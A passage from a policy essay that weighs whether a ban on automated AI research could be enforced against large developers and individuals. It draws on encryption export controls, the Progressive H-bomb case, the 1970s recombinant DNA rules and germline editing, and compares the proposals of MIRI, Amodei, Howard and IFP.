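The student who rents could download the compressed Qwen model and have it running on a good gaming card in an evening. She would then no longer depend on Anthropic, but she would have a weaker assistant and far less computing power for experiments. Replacing the rented chips would cost roughly $250,000, so she would still depend on a cloud company for larger experiments.

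## What earlier limits on dispersed research achieved

Governments and scientists have tried several times to restrict research that people could do in many places, with mixed results. American export controls kept strong encryption out of many commercial products for years, but individual programmers spread it anyway. In 1979 a court stopped a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and within about six months other people had published the secret. Restrictions worked much better in biology. Biologists largely followed the rules on recombinant DNA that they had asked for, and only one scientist has publicly admitted to making gene-edited babies. But biologists needed laboratories, and their universities and funders could punish them, whereas someone who does automated AI research at home needs neither a laboratory nor a funder.

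### American controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. From the 1950s the US government classed encryption as a munition, like tanks and missiles, and made exporting it without a licence a crime. Americans could still study encryption and use it at home, but officials defined "export" so broadly that showing a program to a foreign student in an American classroom could count.

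In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, wrote to the engineering society IEEE about its cryptography papers. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*, he warned that such technology, if it spread without control, "could have more than academic effect". IEEE held its next symposium anyway. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing. The government took no action, and the NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work.

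The NSA had more power over inventors who applied for patents. It put a secrecy order on an application by George Davida, a University of Wisconsin professor, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The government lifted the order in 1978 after academics protested.

The controls worked best against large companies, which needed licences to sell their products abroad. Many sold foreign customers a deliberately weak version with a 40-bit key. Such a key has 2^40 possible values, or about a trillion. In 1995 a French student found one of these keys in eight days by trying values on about 120 computers. A 128-bit key has 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

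Individuals were much harder to stop. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for violating the Arms Export Control Act and dropped the case in 1996. Tailored Access' *Looking Back at the Start of the Crypto Wars* quotes Zimmermann's view that the investigation only made PGP more popular. The later export rules didn't cover printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of PGP code and rebuilt the program.

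The government's rules covered Zimmermann, and he was easy to identify because he had put his name on PGP. But the government failed at deterrence and at cutting off access, because prosecuting him would not have removed any copies. This failure had large consequences because anyone who ran PGP got strong encryption at once, whereas someone who downloads a better training method still needs chips to get much out of it.

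In January 2000 the U.S. government dropped most of its licensing requirements for retail and open-source encryption, partly to take account of how open-source developers work, according to the text in EPIC's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control*. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history*, an advocacy group's statement, credits the change to a recognition that strong encryption was good for the economy, internet security and civil liberties.

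### Source code as speech

The government was also losing in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in a paper, in source code (the human-readable text of a program) and in English instructions. The State Department told him he would need a licence to publish any of them, though it exempted the paper after he sued. The government controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a short, fixed-length output. Bernstein created Snuffle partly to make a political point by showing how easily a programmer could build encryption from a hash function. His code took up fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything until someone added a hash function.

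In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as economists use graphs. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, or censorship before publication, which American courts very rarely allow. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline once an application went to the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

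The government had argued that code differs from a recipe because it can control a computer directly. The judges replied that a computer can't use source code until another program translates it. They added that speech does not lose its protection just because it also does something. They pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this should not give the government power to censor speech.

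That 1999 argument applies rather well to research agents. In Autoresearch, the agent acts directly on plain-English instructions. The student would therefore get little help from the point about translation, but her situation closely matches the one about spoken commands.

The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. He wrote that most people who download it want to use it and have no interest in discussing it, so he would have treated exporting it as conduct. A government that wanted to ban research-agent software would probably make the same argument, which would have some merit because most people who download an agent also want to run it.

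The panel's opinion in *Bernstein* did not settle that code is speech, although people often cite it for that. The majority said that much software is not expressive, and it took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In September 1999 a short order, also titled *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court. There a government lawyer said in 2002 that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules, according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003). The trial judge ended the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, gives her reason as lack of standing (Bernstein had no injury he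 could sue over), while Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, gives it as ripeness (the dispute was still hypothetical).

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, set a better precedent for the student in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code but said he would need a licence to export an electronic copy containing the same kind of software. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

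The court also held that judges should consider what code can do when deciding whether the government may regulate it. The government must show that the harm is real, not conjectural, and that the regulation would directly and materially reduce it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed this test. A law against AI research code might have trouble passing it while the evidence on runaway progress remains disputed.

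### The hydrogen bomb article

In March 1979 the US government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The physicist Hans Bethe told the court that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew the ideas in the article. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in western Wisconsin granted an injunction.

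Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would do serious but repairable damage to press freedom, while wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war. Supporters of a ban on automated AI research could make almost exactly the same argument.

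The injunction soon became pointless. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in MTSU's encyclopedia of the First Amendment. *The Progressive* asked Warren to lift the injunction because the three key ideas were already public, according to the court's later opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Warren classified part of his answer, so the defendants couldn't read it. Then Charles Hansen, who had worked out the design for himself, described it in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government gave up, and the magazine published the article in November.

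The leak mattered less than the judge had feared. Five countries had hydrogen bombs in 1979, and only India and North Korea have claimed to test one since. A country with the article still needs nuclear material and a sophisticated weapons industry, which are expensive and hard to hide.

### Forbidding experiments and forbidding publication

An American ban would probably be easiest to defend in court if it forbade people to run certain experiments. The government already restricts many kinds of scientific conduct. A biologist must register with the government to keep anthrax, and a chemist may not make nerve gas to test a theory. A law against letting an AI agent run training experiments would similarly regulate what people do with their chips. The student might object that she runs experiments to find out what to write, and a court might then ask the government to prove a real harm, as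 the Sixth Circuit did. But American courts have not clearly recognised a right to do research.

Under such a law, the student could still think about training methods, write code by hand, and publish her ideas and code, but she couldn't leave an agent to run six hundred experiments overnight. Those experiments are the part of her work that inspectors are least able to see. Her papers are easy to find, but the government would struggle to forbid them.

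To stop a paper before publication on national-security grounds, the government would have to show something like direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Two Supreme Court justices proposed that standard in 1971, when the court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the bomb article met that standard. A paper on a better learning-rate schedule almost certainly would not, because any disaster would come only after other people had used the method to build much larger models. Prosecuting the author afterwards would avoid the rules on prior restraint, but the First Amendment would still apply.

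A licensing system with clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge might fare better in court, since the Ninth Circuit panel objected to the lack of all three. The pre-publication review that Scher suggests would need similar safeguards in the United States. The treaty draft that counts teaching and publishing as forbidden assistance would face even more legal trouble.

Model weights are a harder case because nobody can read billions of parameters the way a programmer reads source code. They look more like object code, on which the Ninth Circuit panel took no position. A ban on releasing weights might therefore survive a court challenge even if a ban on papers would not. Publishers could reply that researchers use weights to communicate results, and courts have not settled the question.

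Current export rules reflect these disputes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still controls encryption, but its *§ 742.15 Encryption items* says this is because of what the software can do, not because of any ideas it conveys. Publicly available source code is exempt, though developers who use non-standard cryptography must email the government a link or a copy. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* explains that building a product on open-source code does not exempt the whole product.

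The general exclusion for published research is broader. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the export rules do not cover unclassified technology or software that anyone can get without restriction, for instance from a public website. Authors can also send manuscripts to foreign reviewers. The next section, § 734.8 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), excludes fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. It defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily share, and for which the researchers have not accepted commercial or national-security restrictions.

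The student's project would qualify from the start if she planned to publish it, but a start-up that kept its training method secret would not. A ban built on export controls would miss most academics and open-source projects if it kept these exclusions. A new law directly banning automated AI research could omit them, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

The exclusion for published software does not cover files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun or its frame. With a similar exception, a ban could restrict software that is ready to run automated AI research but not papers about such software. This might not achieve much once the software was out. In 2013 people downloaded the files for a plastic pistol called the Liberator about 100,000 times in two days, before its designer took them down at the State Department's request.

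### Recombinant DNA

While Warren was considering the bomb article, the Federation of American Scientists warned him that other technologies could raise the same conflict. It gave the example of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, which biologists had already restricted.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. Few laboratories could do the work yet, and no one is known to have openly violated the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules.

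The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to the sealed kind used for the deadliest viruses. For riskier experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its NIH funding, and universities set up committees to check the work.

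Privately funded companies were outside this system. Congress considered bills to cover them in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, so companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. But Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance that applied to private firms as well as Harvard and MIT.

Some scientists broke the rules under competitive pressure. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the rat gene for insulin and used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and started again with approved DNA, but the journal *Science* reported the violation that autumn. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without his university's approval. NIH took away some of his grants, and he lost a senior post. In both cases, others in the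 profession found out and had some way to punish those responsible.

Others went to great trouble to comply with the guidelines. In 1978 a Harvard team went to a high-security military laboratory at Porton Down in England to try to copy the human insulin gene, because it had no suitable laboratory at home. The attempt failed. Genentech, a new company, succeeded first by using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines treated less strictly.

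Compliance was easier because scientists could usually do an experiment if they took enough precautions. NIH also began to relax the rules in 1978, as scientists did more experiments without causing harm. A ban on automated AI research would require a much larger sacrifice, since the student would have to give up her method with no promise of getting it back. It is hard to judge how much the gap in NIH's coverage of private laboratories mattered. The feared accidents did not happen there, but they did not happen after NIH relaxed its rules either, so the experiments may never have been very dangerous.

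Federal money also reached most of the people who mattered in 1970s biology, whereas private companies do most of the frontier research in AI.

### Gene-edited babies

Human germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so any resulting child can pass the change on. By 2020 some 75 countries prohibited using it to start a pregnancy, a few of them with exceptions, and no country expressly allowed it. The United States bans it indirectly. Each year since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of it, so nobody can get permission to run one.

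In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade this but carried no specific criminal penalty.

Nobody detected He Jiankui's project in time to stop it. He had used forged ethics documents, and several foreign scientists knew about his plans but did not raise the alarm publicly. A journalist found the project in a register of clinical trials after the twins were born. He was about to speak at an international conference and seems to have expected praise.

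Instead, scientists around the world condemned him, and his university fired him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. It also sentenced two of his colleagues. A third edited child had been born by then. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos.

He Jiankui's punishment may have helped deter other scientists. In 2019 a Russian scientist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to edit embryos for pregnancy, but he did not go ahead after the health ministry called it premature. No other scientist has publicly announced the birth of a gene-edited baby. But He Jiankui returned to gene-editing research after leaving prison in 2022, and in 2025 at least two American start-ups announced plans to study embryo editing. The ban may come under more pressure if people think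 embryo editing could be profitable.

The editing tools are fairly cheap, and thousands of laboratories use them. The ban has probably held because a scientist who wants to make a baby from an edited embryo also needs eggs, a fertility clinic, doctors and a willing couple, and any of these people might refuse or tell others. The student needs no such help to use what her agent finds. Even one violation of the embryo-editing ban mattered a great deal to the children involved, but it did not make the next one much easier, whereas a better training method helps everyone who downloads it.

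### How AI research compares

The table compares the conditions that made each limit easier or harder to follow.

| | Encryption | Hydrogen bomb article | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Germline editing | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for a laboratory | None | None to publish; heavy industry to build a bomb | Yes | Yes, and a fertility clinic | None for small experiments; a large cluster for frontier training |
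| Few suppliers | No | Yes, for nuclear material | Partly | For clinics, but not for editing tools | For new chips and the best models, but not for existing copies |
| Dependence on grants | Academics only | None | High in universities, none in companies | Low; He raised private money | High for many academics, none for companies or hobbyists |
| Professional stigma | Low; many programmers admired violators | Scientists and journalists disagreed | Moderate | Very high | Low so far |
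| Commercial value | High | Low | High by the late 1970s | Low so far | Very high |
| Ease of copying | A download | Easy for the article, very hard for the bomb | Took skill and materials | Each attempt needs patients | A download |

Automated AI research most resembles encryption. Both are commercially valuable, easy to copy and can be done at home, and neither carries much stigma. If the comparison holds, companies would mostly obey a ban because they have customers and offices, while some individuals would ignore it and publish the results under their own names. Unlike encryption, AI research depends on chips, so a government that lost control of a training method could still control the largest clusters, much as governments control nuclear material.

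The biological cases offer some hope that a ban could work on smaller projects too. Academics obeyed rules that slowed their work and sometimes lost them a discovery, partly because respected colleagues had asked for them. AI researchers could develop a similar norm, and the 1,300 company employees who signed the letter on pacing automated research may be an early sign of one. But Berg's group acted before anyone was selling products made with recombinant DNA, whereas automated research is already part of how AI companies make money. Scher also thinks banned AI research would be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

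### What these cases leave uncertain

Four cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most. The two limits that scientists mostly obeyed were both in biology, where researchers needed laboratories and also faced disapproval from their colleagues. It is therefore hard to tell whether the need for laboratories or the disapproval did more to make them comply. Other cases might also give a different impression.

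Compliance with these bans may have been worse than the record shows, because nobody can count secret violations. While Western biologists debated safety rules, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a programme to develop biological weapons, partly through genetic engineering. It employed tens of thousands of people and continued for years after the Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning such weapons. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. He Jiankui wanted the world to know that he had edited embryos, but a scientist who did the same and kept quiet would be missing from the record.

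These restrictions all applied to research that people had to do themselves. In 1975, someone who wanted to break the rules on recombinant DNA usually needed years of training and a place in a laboratory, so they had colleagues who might notice and a career to lose. A hobbyist who uses an AI agent to do the research may not have colleagues who would notice or a research career to lose.

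## Whether a ban that binds only large developers would be enough

A ban could miss the student and still prevent superintelligence, or at least delay it for a long time. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Large developers do most of the research that moves frontier AI forward.
2. The law, the disapproval of colleagues and a shortage of chips would slow everyone else down.
3. Nobody could turn a small actor's discovery into a frontier model without inspectors noticing.
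4. Stopping the large developers would therefore buy enough time, even if some small actors carried on.

A ban can end up binding only large developers in two ways. The law might exempt small actors, as Amodei's proposal would, or it might restrict the research for everyone, as MIRI wants, but in practice be enforced only against companies. A general ban would give a student doing this research a legal reason to stop even if no inspector ever visited her, while an exemption would give her none. The forecasts of how far a ban would reduce research all assume a general ban, so they don't support an exemption.

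### How much of the research large developers do

Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026, three times as many as Lermen assumed when he calculated how much unreadable output automated research would produce. The student, who uses two of her eight chips to run her agent's model, has only a handful of agents. The gap will probably grow. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will rise from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

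METR's assessment of Anthropic is a better guide to what AI agents achieve than the number of agents, because METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing does not explain this, and that it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in 1.9 years at its old pace, and AI accounted for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years.

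All of these numbers are uncertain. Lorica adds that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveats that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Employees guessed in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Outsiders can't check much of the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

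Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, so the acceleration came from adding AI to a large skilled staff with a lot of chips. The student can download a model that is only some months behind, but she doesn't have that staff or those chips.

The best evidence that a ban on large developers alone would not be enough is Barnett's count of past innovations, seven of which came from academics. METR measured how fast one company's models improved, not where the ideas came from. But companies picked those ideas out of thousands of papers, tested them on large models and made them work together. Gundlach and colleagues also traced most of the efficiency gain they could explain to two methods that help most at large scale.

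A company's share of ordinary progress matters less if one discovery could be enough. In *Why a research ban?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a single 2017 paper on the Transformer started the current wave of language models. They don't know how many more breakthroughs are needed before AI systems can build smarter successors, but suggest it could be one or five. The Transformer came from Google, but its inventors needed less hardware than the student has. Large developers very likely make most of the steady improvements, but it wouldn't be very surprising if the next big idea came from somewhere else.

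### How far a ban would deter everyone else

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, because most people avoid doing things that seriously upset international law enforcement. Police and intelligence agencies would then deal with the remaining 0.1%, who would also lose most of their academic funding. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to pursue secret AI research with the same conviction as they would uranium enrichment in a garage.

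If the 99.9% estimate held for 20,000 AI researchers, 20 would carry on. But the estimate is for people in general, most of whom have no wish to publish an AI algorithm, so it is probably too optimistic for researchers. It also covers only publishing. A researcher who is afraid to publish may still run experiments at home, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some might share results through an underground network.

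Scher's estimate fits the question better because it is about research itself. Scher expects total effort on frontier research to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level if the research becomes a crime, possibly with prison sentences, and investors withdraw. Scher notes that the result depends on how credible the enforcement is, and effort might creep back up if several years went by without anyone being caught. Both figures are informal judgements, not based on data about how researchers respond to bans. Historical precedents could support high or low compliance, depending on whether AI researchers behave more like the biologists of 1975 or the programmers who spread PGP.

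Biologists complied partly because they were worried about their own experiments. Academics in AI seem less worried than people at the companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of the frontier-company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research. The academics were more divided, more often expected major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

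The difference seems to be partly cultural. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. A doctoral student said anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor from China said people there mostly thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away. Academics who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to shun a colleague who leaves an agent running overnight, and would be less likely to report that colleague.

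The study can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed may care about the subject more than those who didn't. Ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants. One researcher devised the categories for the transcripts and no one else checked them, and Claude sorted some of the answers. The interviews took place a year before METR's assessment, and some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since.

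Counting people may also understate how much research continues under a ban. Scher warns that AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. If only 1% of today's researchers defied the ban, but each had agents that did the work of ten people, they would do as much work as 10% of today's researchers, though their supply of chips would limit how much of that work was useful.

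### From research effort to research speed

A 90% fall in effort does not necessarily mean a 90% fall in progress. A simple way to relate the two is

speed = effort^λ

where speed and effort are fractions of their levels before the ban. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace of research depends on how much of it people do at once. If λ is 1, halving the effort halves the speed. If λ is 0.5, halving the effort still leaves 71% of the speed.

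The table applies this to Scher's range. The MIRI agreement bans training above one computing threshold and requires no approval below another that is 100 times lower. The last column shows how long better methods would take to cut the computing needed for a given model by that factor of 100. Without a research ban, that takes 4.2 years at the rate Scher and colleagues cite.

| λ | Speed with 1% of the effort | Speed with 10% of the effort | Time for a hundredfold saving |
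|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 42 to 420 years |
| 0.5 | 10% | 32% | 13 to 42 years |
| 0.3 | 25% | 50% | 8 to 17 years |

The length of the delay depends heavily on λ. With 10% of the effort left, a ban would add almost 38 years if λ is 1 and about four if it is 0.3. The longest times are not serious predictions, since nobody can say what AI research will look like in a century.

There are good reasons to think λ is below 1. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so if five groups are about to find the same method, stopping four of them may delay it very little. Funders also tend to drop their weakest projects first when they cut budgets. But a ban would remove the best-equipped teams, and the people left could not publish openly, hire freely or meet at conferences. Their research could slow by more than the fall in effort, which would mean a λ above 1.

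Past progress can't easily settle the question. Economists often model research with an equation like

g = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is how efficient the methods already are, g is the yearly growth rate of A, E is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If effort grows at a steady rate of n a year and g stays constant, the growth in effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λn = βg. Researchers can therefore learn only the ratio of λ to β from a steady record. The record fits λ = 1 and β = 1 just as well as λ = 0.3 and β = 0.3, but after a 99% cut in effort, the first pair predicts 1% of the old speed and the second predicts 25%. Researchers would need to see a large, sudden change in effort to tell the pairs apart, and AI has had no such drop.

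The formula covers only progress from better methods. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that software, including better data and agent tools, accounted for about half of AI progress over five years. More computing would account for the other half. If a ban also stopped training runs from growing, the progress from computing would stop, whatever the value of λ. With 10% of the effort and a λ of 0.5, AI as a whole would then advance at about 16% of its old pace.

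### Whether anyone could scale up a discovery unseen

Large clusters are easier to find than a student who discovers a new training method. If she published it, a review of training code on monitored clusters could detect the unfamiliar method in use. Her discovery would then be public, but nobody could lawfully use it. This is the main reason to think a ban could tolerate some research by small actors.

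A ban that binds only large developers works only if someone monitors the computing clusters. The MIRI agreement would require this monitoring, but Amodei's proposal does not require it for companies outside the frontier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability levels without matching safety measures, which he prefers to caps on computing. A regulator would know what the leading companies were training because outside evaluators would work inside them. It might not hear about a new company with 5,000 rented chips and an efficient method until the model was finished.

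A more efficient method could also remove the need for a large cluster. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about algorithms that would let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware. Once such algorithms exist, they write, measures against superintelligence "would need to become onerous, and would fail more quickly". Supporters of a narrow ban can reply that the required computing falls gradually, which gives governments time to lower their thresholds. But governments might not notice the fall if researchers stopped publishing their discoveries. Better agent software is even harder to contain, because it needs no large training run.

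Whether the delay is long enough depends on what it is for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asks for a slower pace so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A few extra years might be plenty for that. MIRI wants to halt progress toward superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, and nobody knows how long that will take. Eight years could be too short, in which case a ban that let slow progress continue would eventually fail.

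### Talent and money that move to exempt projects

An exemption gives researchers a reason to move. Suppose large developers account for 90% of research effort, and a ban stops all of it. If λ were 0.5, the remaining 10% would keep progress going at 32% of its old speed. If a fifth of the large developers' effort moved to exempt start-ups and universities, the remaining effort would rise to 28% of the original total, and progress would run at 53% of its old speed. These shares are invented, because nobody has measured how much research would move, but even modest movement could undo a good part of the ban's effect.

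The people who moved would take valuable knowledge with them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had redacted METR's report partly because publishing the causes of its acceleration "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anyone who helped produce that acceleration could take much of the same knowledge to a new employer. Confidentiality agreements would prevent some of this, but engineers would still remember which experiments had failed.

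One of IFP's tests for any new policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. IFP does not discuss exemptions for small actors, but an exemption based on size could fail this test. If a careful company with 10,000 chips had to stop automated AI research, a careless one with 200 could hire away its staff and continue.

The need for chips would limit how much research could move to exempt start-ups. A start-up that hired a hundred of Anthropic's researchers would need far more computing for their work, and if it rented enough, it would no longer qualify as small. A legislator could also count affiliated companies together, so that a large developer couldn't split itself into exempt pieces or pay a university to do the work. Many researchers would not need to leave. Under MIRI's plan, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling their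 existing models, as Scher points out. Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff from areas such as reinforcement learning and pre-training to safety and similar work, and is moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

The incentive to move also depends on how strict the ban is. Few people would quit over a 90-day wait, but many might quit over a permanent ban. A stricter ban on large developers therefore makes it more important to cover small actors too.

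### Who would hold the power

Extending the ban to small actors creates a different danger if the law exempts a few approved companies or government laboratories, because those few could gain an enormous advantage from automating AI research. IFP warns that a leading company's internal models could become far more capable than the ones it sells, giving it unusual economic power or an edge in hacking and persuasion. It considers these risks speculative but plausible.

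Some researchers expect companies to withhold models from the public even without a ban. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The study's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 out of 25, for advanced coding or research systems. Participants most often gave competition as the reason, followed by a shortage of chips, since a chip that serves customers can't run experiments. Six participants worried about concentrated power. One feared that the first group to automate AI research could gain permanent control over AI's development.

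A ban that also stopped the large developers would not give them this advantage, but it would give power to whoever enforced it. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed thought that enforcing a limit on self-improvement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. If an agency could search any university server for signs of AI research, a government that disliked a particular university would be tempted to use the agency against it.

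Exempting small actors would do only a little to balance the power of large ones, because the student with her eight chips can't match a company with 30,000 agents. Academics and open-source developers are probably more useful as outside critics who can test companies' claims and study their models. They need access to good models for that, and they could keep it under a law that let them study AI but not automate the search for better training methods.

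### Four ways to draw the line

MIRI holds that the law should cover everyone, even though inspectors will miss some people. A general ban can work without catching every violator, since most people obey serious laws and those who don't would lose funding, colleagues and a place to publish. It also avoids an exemption that would have to shrink as training became cheaper. But a general ban would prohibit a lot of harmless research and be enforced against people who mostly pose no danger. These drawbacks are easier to accept if one breakthrough could be fatal, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, than if progress comes from thousands of small steps.

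Amodei would bind only companies at or near the frontier, and would slow them rather than stop them, partly so that authoritarian states do not build powerful AI first. During his 60-to-90-day wait, a company could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to develop its next frontier models. His exemption for small actors is easier to defend than an exemption from a total ban would be, because the wait is about as long as the shortest measured open-weight lags. A small actor would therefore seldom have an equally good open model before the company could use its own for development. Extending the wait to a year would weaken this defence, because open models might catch up before it ended.

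The usual complaint about Amodei's plan is that it would barely slow the companies it covers. Häggström compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would go through six more generations after self-improvement took off. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, and six of Anthropic's present 14-day waits would add 12 weeks. The real delay would be shorter, because the company could keep working with its older models. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and has said Anthropic may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

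Howard's plan reverses the usual approach by restricting only the company with the best model and leaving a student free to use that model for her research. Howard argues, in a passage Willison quotes, that this would avoid "a dangerous power imbalance", which Howard thinks Anthropic made worse by keeping its best model for its own research while restricting other people's. If a lack of chips is the main limit on small actors, giving them a better model adds little risk. But rival companies have the chips and could take turns building the best model, so the plan needs some limit on every large developer.

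IFP wants the government to decide which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm, set thresholds for them, and act only if companies cross those thresholds, rather than ban automated research now. This would give companies a reason to move chips and staff from the riskiest work to safety research or to making existing AI more widely available. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing body, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify everything its chips do. It also fears that a public frightened by AI might otherwise demand crude measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

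This approach does little harm if runaway progress never comes, and it leaves the student alone for now. It has some support among the people Field and colleagues interviewed, who disagreed about fixed limits on self-improvement but almost all favoured more transparency. One objected that a limit could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. IFP's plan has the same problem, and IFP asks how long policymakers would have to act if progress stays exponential. It cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation from METR's newer findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If that is even roughly right, the government may need the verifiable data centre before it is finished.
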